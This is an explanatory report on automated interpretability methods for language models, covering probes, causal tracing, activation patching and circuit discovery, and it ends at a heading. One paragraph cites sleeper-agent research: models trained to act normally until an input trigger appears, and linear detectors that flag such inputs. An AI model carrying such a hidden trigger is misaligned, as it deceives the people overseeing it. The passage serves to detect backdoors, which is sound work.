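# Automated methods for locating and editing internal representations in large neural networks

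## What does it mean to find or change something inside a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called weights. A training algorithm sets the weights by making small corrections over many examples. Large language models are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. No programmer enters facts into such a model, yet it will complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", so the information must be somewhere in its numbers. An internal representation is a pattern in those numbers that carries information about something, such as a fact, a concept or a plan.

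Over the past decade, researchers have built automated methods to locate, read and change such patterns. Most of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's aim as explaining how a model computes its output, whereas behavioural testing records only which outputs follow from which inputs. The value of any of these methods depends on whether it finds what the model really uses and whether it still works on larger models.

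### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A program called a tokenizer first cuts a prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", into tokens. These come from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Common words are usually one token each, while rarer names are split into several. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Pietro Mennea", which becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea".

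Each token has its own vector, that is, a list of numbers learned in training. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer updates the stream $h$ in two steps:

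$$h' = h + \text{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h')$$

Each step only adds to the vector, so the final vector equals the initial one plus every contribution along the way. Researchers can therefore meaningfully ask what a single component contributed.

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. For each position, a head assigns weights that add up to one across that position and all earlier ones. It uses these weights to mix transformed versions of the positions' vectors, then adds the result to the current position's vector. Because GPT-style models don't use later positions, the vector at "Eiffel" cannot contain information from "Tower", and the whole name is first available at the end of "Tower".

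The MLP layer is the feed-forward part, which processes each position separately:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ expands the vector, typically to four times its length. The function $\sigma$, in its simplest form, replaces negative entries with zero, and $W_2$ maps the result back to the original length. The entries of the expanded vector are the neurons.

After the last layer, the model uses only the vector at the final position, "of". Another matrix turns it into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If the model is right, "Paris" has the highest probability.

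Geva and colleagues found that GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J use this arithmetic to recall a fact in a fairly regular order. In the Eiffel sentence, early MLP layers would add many attributes of the tower to the vector at "Tower", and information about the relation, "is in the city of", would reach the final position. Attention heads in the upper layers would then carry the matching attribute from "Tower" to the final position. Heads extracted the attribute this way in about 70% of predictions.

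### Activations and weights, reading and intervening

An activation is the vector of numbers that a part of the network produces while processing a given input. The weights stay fixed from one input to the next, so replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Space Needle" in a prompt changes only the activations from that point on. Asking where a fact is can therefore mean asking which activations carry it during a particular run, or which weights produce it whenever the subject comes up. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) addresses the two questions separately. It first intervenes on activations to trace how information flows, and then on weights to test where the model stores facts.

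An edit to an activation lasts only for the run in which someone applies it, while an edit to the weights affects every later input, including inputs it wasn't meant to affect.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) also distinguishes methods that observe a network from methods that intervene in it. Observational methods look for structure in the network's numbers without changing the computation, while interventional methods change some of those numbers and measure the effect on the output. Only intervention directly tests cause and effect, and much of the disagreement about these methods comes from treating observational evidence as if it came from an intervention.

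### Concepts as directions

Some neurons come close to representing a single concept, but many respond to several that seem unrelated. There is even less reason to expect each coordinate of the residual stream to represent one concept, because the individual coordinates have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour.

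Researchers therefore look for directions, which are lines in activation space along which some property of the input varies. In a well-known example, which *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) repeats, subtracting the word vector for "women" from the one for "men" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king". The difference behaves like a direction for gender. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, whose activation vector would lie far along the directions for "tallness", "pyramid" and "peak" at once.

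The linear representation hypothesis generalises this. In its strong form, an activation is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions,

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly the concept is present. To estimate that strength, one takes the dot product $\phi_i \cdot h$: multiply matching entries and add up the results. A model may hold far more such directions than it has dimensions, which is one motive for sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large dictionary of directions without anyone naming the concepts first.

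*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothesis some theoretical support. It shows in a simplified mathematical model that next-token prediction and the usual training algorithm together favour linear representations, and it confirms some of the model's predictions on LLaMA-2. But Barez and colleagues also list counterexamples, including concepts spread over several interacting subspaces. They treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems right. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes a family of such hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same.

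### A probe in two dimensions

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. Suppose that a layer's activations had only two entries, and that a researcher recorded them for six landmarks:

| Landmarks | Activations | First entry minus second |
|---|---|---|
| In France | (2, 1), (4, 3), (6, 5) | +1, +1, +1 |
| Elsewhere | (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) | −1, −1, −1 |

Neither entry separates the groups by itself. The French landmarks have first entries 2, 4 and 6 and the others have 1, 3 and 5, so no threshold divides them. The first entry minus the second separates them perfectly. This difference is the score $w \cdot h$ with $w = (1, -1)$, and the boundary is the line where both entries are equal. Subtracting the average for the other landmarks, (3, 4), from the average for the French ones, (4, 3), gives the same direction, (1, −1). A new activation of (7, 4) scores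 3, so the probe assigns it to France.

A logistic probe turns the score into a probability, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)})$. An algorithm finds $w$ and $b$ by reducing the error on labelled examples, and the researcher then measures accuracy on examples held back from training. The procedure is the same for a real model, but the vectors have thousands of entries. These probes are supervised because someone has to supply the labels; other methods try to do without labels.

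The same direction can serve for an intervention. Adding (1, −1) to (3, 4) gives (4, 3), which is one of the French activations. It is also possible to erase the distinction, by removing from each activation its component along $w$:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

This maps both (4, 3) and (3, 4) to (3.5, 3.5), and the two points in each other pair also map to a single point, so no probe of any kind could distinguish the groups.

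Now suppose the next layer computes only the sum of the two entries. It gets 7 from (4, 3), (3, 4) and (3.5, 3.5). The probe is right every time, but the information it reads has no effect on anything the network does next.

### Is the information in the model or in the probe?

A probe can also succeed because it has learned the task by itself. If the activations identify each word, a flexible enough classifier can memorise which label goes with which word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced what became the standard check, a control task in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random part-of-speech tag and keeps it wherever the word occurs. The model can't have learned such tags from language, so a probe can predict them only by memorising. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

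They ran the test on the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates the spread of transformers, with 45 tags:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are nearly tied on real tags. But the large MLP probe does almost as well on random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is little evidence about what ELMo encodes. Comparing results with those on random tags can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to pick up in the first layer.

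Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to control tasks because "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on context, while the control task always gives it the same tag. The best possible solution to the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it a poor match for a real language task. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which counts a probe's complexity against it. Selectivity is still used, however. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used it to follow 12 linguistic concepts through the training of two models from Pythia, a family of open models with published training checkpoints.

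### Present but not used

High selectivity is evidence that the information is in the activations, but several experiments show that activations can contain information the model does not use.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these models with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. In a related comparison, starting with random vectors instead cut the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%.

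Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT, a Google language model, uses the properties that probes detect in it. They repeated the erasing step from the two-dimensional example until no linear classifier could recover a property from the final layer. Erasing coarse part of speech cut accuracy at predicting words from 94.1% to 61.9%, while erasing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%, so BERT seems to rely on part of speech. A probe also detected the beginnings of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer, but erasing them left word prediction at 94.2%. BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, or hold a second copy that the erasure missed.

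More recent models show the same gap. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight training checkpoints. After 1,000 training steps, a linear probe could read the target variable almost perfectly at every model size. But when Xun added the probe's direction to the residual stream, the effect on the answer was no clearer than that of random directions in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. In four of the other five, it moved the answer the wrong way. This was the simplest possible intervention, made at a single site, so the result is evidence against steering with the probe's direction but not against steering in general.

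Even when a direction has a proven effect, some parts of it may not contribute. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke one such direction, a truth probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B, into the features of a sparse autoencoder. Removing features that ranked high both in the probe and in their estimated influence on the model's answer flipped 13 to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that ranked high only in the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other.

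For some purposes, it is enough to know that a network contains certain information. Barez and colleagues cite work on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the input. In that work, a simple linear detector separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones with a score above 99%, where chance is 50%. A detector like this can flag triggered inputs without identifying what causes the behaviour, but repairing the behaviour requires knowing the cause.

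### What "automated" means

Early studies of what networks learn relied heavily on manual inspection. Barez and colleagues recount that in the mid-2010s, researchers examined individual neurons and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. Even the largest version of GPT-2, a small model by present standards, has about 300,000 MLP neurons.

In this report, a method counts as automated if an algorithm or another model does the searching, labelling or editing. An algorithm may test thousands of components for their effect on an answer, a language model may describe what a direction responds to, or a formula may compute the change in weights that replaces one fact with another. People still choose the behaviour to study, the prompts and the measure of success, and a poor choice can invalidate the results.

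In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues at Google introduced concept activation vectors for image classifiers. A user supplies pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and a linear classifier separates their activations from those of random pictures. The resulting direction is used to measure how sensitive a prediction such as "zebra" is to the concept. In 2022 Damai Dai and colleagues described knowledge neurons, which are MLP neurons in BERT that an automatic score identifies as most responsible for a given fact. Suppressing them lowered the probability of the correct answer, and amplifying them raised it. Unlike a plain probe, both methods measure an effect on the output. Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues also published in 2022, extended that kind of measurement to every layer and token position.

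## Where in the network is a fact recalled?

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run, to see how the output changes. Meng and colleagues used a form of it called causal tracing to look for where a model recalls facts. They damaged the input until the model no longer gave the correct answer, then restored one original activation at a time and measured how much the probability of that answer recovered.

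### Causal tracing step by step

The method runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of".

1. In the clean run, the researcher stores every activation and notes the probability of "Paris".
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, so the model can no longer tell which subject the prompt is about.
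3. In the restoration run, the input is just as noisy, but the researcher replaces the residual stream at one layer and one token position with its value from the clean run. Everything after that point runs as usual.

Write $P$ for the probability of the right answer in the clean run, $P_*$ for its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,h}$ for its probability when the clean activation $h$ is back in place. Then

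$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h} - P_*$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Paris" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.50. If restoring the vector at "Tower" in layer 15 raises the probability to 0.40, that vector's indirect effect is 0.30. If restoring the vector at "is" in the same layer raises the probability to 0.12, that vector's indirect effect is only 0.02, so the vector at "Tower" looks far more important.

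Indirect effects don't add up to the total effect. The residual stream in layer 16 still contains whatever was there in layer 15, so restoring either one may bring back the same information.

### Two peaks in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) completes correctly. The correct token had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. They report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

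Activations with large indirect effects lay in two places. One was the last layers at the last token of the prompt. This was expected, because the model computes its answer from that position, and restoring the last vector there fully restores the clean prediction. The other was the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring a single vector there, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect.

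They then restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single output of either kind had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention outputs had the larger effect, peaking at about 8 points around layer 32.

In a further test, they restored a vector at the last subject token but kept the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers now had very little effect, while restoring one in higher layers worked about as well as before. The early vectors therefore seem to depend on the middle MLP layers for their effect, whereas the later ones already contain the result. Fixing the attention outputs instead produced no such difference between layers.

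From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers work like a lookup table. The input identifies the subject, the output contains memorised properties of it, and attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They tested this by changing the weights of one such layer with an editing method called ROME.

Results vary somewhat between facts around these averages. When they chose the best layer separately for each fact, restoring one vector at the last subject token raised the probability to 19.5%, a gain of about 11 points instead of 8.7, though part of that gain comes from picking the maximum. They found similar patterns in models from 334 million to 20 billion parameters. In the two largest, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers at the last subject token was more prominent than in GPT-2, and they suggest it may play a larger part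 in storing facts in these models.

### From the subject to the answer

Causal tracing identifies activations that can restore an answer, but it doesn't track how information moves between positions. Geva and colleagues tracked this with a method they call attention knockout. To stop one position from drawing on another, they set the attention score between the two to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. They blocked attention in several neighbouring layers at once, testing GPT-2 XL and GPT-J each on about 1,200 prompts that the model had answered correctly.

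Cutting the prompt's last position off from the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Cutting it off from the remaining tokens, which express the relation, lowered that probability by 35 to 45%, and the critical layers were earlier. So information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

By then the subject's vector also encodes attributes of the subject. Geva and colleagues multiplied it by the matrix that normally produces the model's output scores to see which tokens scored highest. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. When they set the outputs of early MLP layers to zero, ten layers at a time, this share fell by about 88%. Doing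 the same to attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%, so most of the attributes come from the MLP layers.

The figure of about 70% for extraction by attention is the share of prompts (68.2%) in which the output of at least one attention layer at the last position favoured the model's final answer over every other token. For MLP layers, the share was 31.3%. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens reduced the share for attention layers to 30.2%. The right attribute ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so attention did more than copy the top entry.

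This account is consistent with the causal tracing finding that MLP layers are important at the subject tokens, but it makes it harder to say where the fact is stored. The relevant MLP layers start lower in the network than the peak in layer 15 suggests. In 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of some attention head also linked a subject token to the attribute. Some of the knowledge may therefore be stored in attention weights.

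Both of their tools have limits. Reading a vector through the output matrix is only an approximation, and a poor one in early layers. Blocking attention in some layers can't undo a transfer from an earlier layer, which is why they blocked several layers at once.

Transformers also differ in which components they rely on most to recall facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLP layers are important in GPT-type models, but finds that attention plays a larger role in recall than MLP layers in models based on Qwen, a family of Chinese open-weight models.

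### Noise, metrics and windows

The early peak also depends on the experimental method. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with a gentler form of corruption, which swaps the subject for a similar one. For example, they changed "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in" and looked for the activations that bring "Paris" back in place of "Rome". On 145 pairs of prompts, the peak in GPT-2 XL's middle MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects, where it was hardly visible.

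The researchers suspect that noise disturbs more than the model's knowledge of the subject, and they have some evidence from a different task. In "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary". GPT-2 Small solves this with the help of attention heads that copy the name they attend to. On clean prompts, these heads put an average weight of 0.58 on the right name. With noise on the second "John", they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads worked normally and attended to "John". Restoring the original outputs of the earlier heads that steer them then recovered the original answer completely, but doing the same under noise recovered only about half of the difference between the two names' scores.

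Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the peak under noise is false, and in some arithmetic tasks swapping tokens gave the sharper peak. The two corruptions may also remove different information. Noise can hide that the subject is a landmark at all, while a swap changes only which landmark it is.

The choice of metric matters as well. The usual alternative to probability is the logit difference, the score of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, before softmax. The table gives the total effect of restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token, divided by the total effect at the subject's middle tokens:

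| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token clearly matters most when effects are measured by probability, but it matters less than the middle tokens when the corruption is noise and the metric is logit difference. Probability also can't fall below zero, so if corruption has already brought the right answer's probability close to zero, a component that suppresses that answer will show little effect.

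Restoring several layers together raises the peak further. When they corrupted the input with noise, Zhang and Nanda found that restoring 3, 5 or 10 MLP layers together had 1.40 to 1.75 times the summed effect of restoring each separately. The layers may cooperate, or restoring all of them may keep corrupted information out. Either way, the group's effect can't be assigned to its middle layer. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens where possible, using logit difference, and trying single layers first.

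The evidence is therefore better for an early site at the subject than for a sharp peak in a few MLP layers. Attention knockout supports the early site without adding noise to the input, and the peak weakens considerably under reasonable changes to the method.

### When later components compensate

Patching can also miss components that matter. Suppose one attention head normally adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a later head adds 2 only when the first is missing. Removing the first head then lowers the score by just 1, which greatly understates what that head does in a normal run.

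McGrath and colleagues showed in 2023 that when a researcher removes a component of a language model, later components that are normally dormant can take over. GPT-2 Small has such backup heads for the task with Mary and John. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant, at least when the experiment removes one component at a time.

### Patches that open a dormant pathway

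The opposite error is to find a component that the model doesn't use. It can arise when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole activation. To patch direction $v$, of length one, from prompt A into prompt B, they compute

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\, v$$

which changes only how far the activation lies along $v$. A method called distributed alignment search finds suitable directions automatically, by adjusting $v$ until the patch produces the desired answers.

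*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a network with three hidden units to show how such a search can mislead. For an input $x$, the units take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$, which equals $x$. The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

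Patching the third unit from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5, as it should. But patching along the direction halfway between the first two units gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is again $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. This patch uses the difference between the inputs in the first unit to change the second unit, which is zero in every normal run. Judged by the output alone, this direction looks as good as the third unit.

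An MLP layer has many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used the search to find one direction for the order of the two names in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and another in the residual stream. They then removed the part of each direction that has no effect on later computation. For the residual stream, they approximated this part using the three heads that copy the name.

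| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, inert part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction, inert part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual-stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. The residual-stream direction passes the test because its effect hardly depends on the inert part. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the inert part, and patching the entire MLP activation produces no reduction. Patching facts in GPT-2 XL, for example to turn "Paris" into "Rome", showed the same pattern.

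Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed the search method, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as discoveries about how a network distributes information. They also apply the test to the three-unit network. If one removes the inert part from the third unit's direction, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction fails the test even though everyone agrees it is right.

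Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. They consider a direction that changes 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything. They note that the logit difference can fall by half while the probability of the right name moves only from 0.505 to 0.5025. In the experiment on facts, the search learned each direction from a single pair of facts, so it may have learned only to return one particular answer.

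Their calculation for the toy network is correct, and Makelov and colleagues say that the division into roles is artificial there, since rotating the hidden layer would swap the roles. In GPT-2, though, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP layer with the residual stream. They also defend the partial effect, because several components often share a task, and three that each shift the score by half could together change the answer. Still, neither group believes that this MLP layer normally carries the order of the names. A successful patch along a learned direction needs further support, such as a test on new examples and a comparison with patching the whole component.

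### Activations outside their normal range

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 treated dormant pathways as part of a wider problem, that an intervention can put a network into a state no ordinary input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found this problem with three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and distributed alignment search.

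A shift can be harmless to many conclusions if it doesn't affect later layers, but it is a problem if it triggers a computation that normal inputs never trigger. Grant and colleagues construct a small example in which one unit computes $a + b - c - d$ and outputs zero if the result is negative. For class A, the activations $(a, b, c, d)$ are $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1, 0)$. For class B, they are $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 1)$. The unit outputs zero for all four. Adding the average difference between the classes, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to the first class-B activation gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The unit now outputs 0.5, and this alone changes the network's decision to class A. The network reaches this answer in a way it never uses for real members of class A, even though the experiment seems to confirm that the difference vector encodes the class.

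As a partial remedy, they trained the search to keep patched activations close to normal ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the shift without lowering accuracy, but they stress that a smaller shift can still activate a hidden pathway.

Measuring how unusual a patched activation is might catch the bad cases. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) does this for reward models, which score other models' answers. It flags activations far from the average, relative to their normal spread, and treats a flagged patch as suspect if it also has a sizeable effect.

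Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this idea by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every ordinary test prompt, but an intervention can activate them. Switching them off shows which successful interventions depended on them. Liu and Chen scored each distance measure by how well it separated those interventions from genuine successes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two measures of distance from nearby normal activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a pronoun task, worse than chance. The type of distance that *reward-lens* uses scored between 0.28 and 0.82 across models and tasks.

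Looking at later layers worked better. Liu and Chen restricted each neuron in the later MLP layers to its range in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This method scored 0.82 or higher when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. The score dropped to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when each neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual.

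They then applied the test to the original models, without planted pathways. No successful whole-activation patch depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range, and the share was at most 0.8% for the other standard interventions. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose to about 30% on a grammar task when they barred the search from the most obvious directions. These results are reassuring for ordinary patching, but the test had detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination was unusual. The whole-activation patches also came from pairs of ordinary prompts, so the result doesn't extend to the noisy runs used in causal tracing.

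## Can an algorithm search the whole network for the parts that matter?

Causal tracing tests one vector per layer and token position, but it doesn't show which components pass information to which. To study that, researchers represent the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. Because later layers read what earlier ones add to the residual stream, an edge connects each component to nearly every later one. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that accounts for a given behaviour.

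The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) reports 386,713 in a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and about 1.6 million in an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Testing an edge by activation patching takes at least one more run of the model on every prompt, so testing every edge soon becomes impractical.

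### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. One of their test cases is the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a number above 17. The procedure is as follows:

1. The researcher chooses prompts that produce the behaviour, matching corrupted prompts that don't, and a metric. Here the corrupted prompts have a start year ending in 01, which rules out almost no end year.
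2. The algorithm starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output, visiting each component's incoming edges in turn.
3. It replaces what the edge carries with the value from the corrupted prompt, while every edge it has already removed stays corrupted.
4. If the output changes by less than a threshold $\tau$, it removes the edge for good. Otherwise it puts the edge back.

The usual metric is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the graph so far and $H_{\text{new}}$ the same graph without the edge, the algorithm removes the edge when

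$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

Suppose that $\tau$ is 0.005 and the divergence so far is 0.020. The algorithm removes an edge if the divergence would rise only to 0.021, and keeps it if the divergence would rise to 0.060.

On the task with years, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. It also recovered all five types of component in the manual circuit. This is encouraging, but Conmy and colleagues warn that manual circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss some important ones.

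The algorithm also tends to miss heads that work against the right answer, and its results depend on its settings. On two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm, it did poorly when it replaced activations with ones from corrupted prompts but recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. On another task, the result depended on the order in which it visited the edges. Backup heads can cause this, because the algorithm may discard whichever head it tests first, and the other then looks indispensable.

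### Estimating every patch at once

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, replaces the separate runs with an estimate from calculus. Let $M(a)$ be the metric as a function of one activation $a$, and let $a'$ be the value of that activation in the corrupted run. For a small change, a function is close to its tangent line:

$$M(a') \approx M(a) + (a' - a) \cdot \nabla M(a)$$

The effect of the patch is therefore approximately the change in the activation multiplied by the gradient, the rate at which the metric changes with the activation. One forward pass on each prompt gives all the values of $a$ and $a'$, and one backward pass gives the gradient for every activation in the network. The score for an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is the change in $u$'s output multiplied by the gradient at $v$'s input. These three passes are enough to score every edge, and the circuit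 consists of the edges with the largest scores.

Wu and Barez report that ACDC took about five hours on an Nvidia A100 to find the circuit for a single prompt in GPT-2 Large, while attribution patching took less than ten seconds.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared both methods with circuits found by hand on three tasks. Attribution patching gave the closer match on two, and ACDC on the third. But attribution patching estimated individual effects poorly. In a small model that completes Python documentation, its estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were on average about twice the true size. Since a rough ranking may be enough to discard most edges, Syed and colleagues suggest running attribution patching first and ACDC on what remains.

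### Where the tangent line fails

For example, a network's metric might depend on one activation through the S-shaped function $M(a) = 10/(1 + e^{-a})$, which is steep around zero and nearly flat, or saturated, at both ends.

If a patch changes $a$ from 0.5 to −0.5, the metric falls from 6.22 to 3.78, a true effect of −2.45. The gradient at 0.5 is 2.35, and multiplying it by the change of −1 gives an estimate of −2.35, which is close to the true effect.

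Now suppose the patch changes $a$ from 5 to −1. The metric falls from 9.93 to 2.69, a true effect of −7.24. But the gradient at 5 is only 0.066, so attribution patching estimates the effect as 0.066 × (−6) ≈ −0.40. It would rank this activation as unimportant, although most of the metric depends on it.

KL divergence causes an extreme version of this problem. Before any patch, the two outputs being compared are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum, its gradient is zero, and every edge gets a score of zero.

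There are several ways to improve the estimate. One is to average the gradient over points between the two values. Another is to include the curvature of the function as well as its slope, either in a single step or in several smaller ones. For the patch from 5 to −1, the results are:

| Method | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| True effect | −7.24 |
| Attribution patching | −0.40 |
| Gradient averaged over five points | −5.98 |
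| Slope and curvature, one step | −1.58 |
| Slope and curvature, five steps | −7.45 |

### Averaging gradients

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, applied the averaging idea to edges, in a method called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). They blend the token vectors of the clean prompt, $x$, with those of the corrupted prompt, $x'$, in $m$ different proportions:

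$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the two prompts, and $L$ is the metric with its sign reversed. Five blends were enough, so the method is still fast. It also works with KL divergence.

On all six tasks tested in GPT-2 Small, these scores had a correlation above 0.8 with true patching effects, higher than for plain attribution patching. The improvement was mainly among the highest-ranked edges. On verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are"), plain attribution patching scored the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP layer too low, and the circuits it found didn't work at all until they had 1,000 edges.

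### Replacing the gradient

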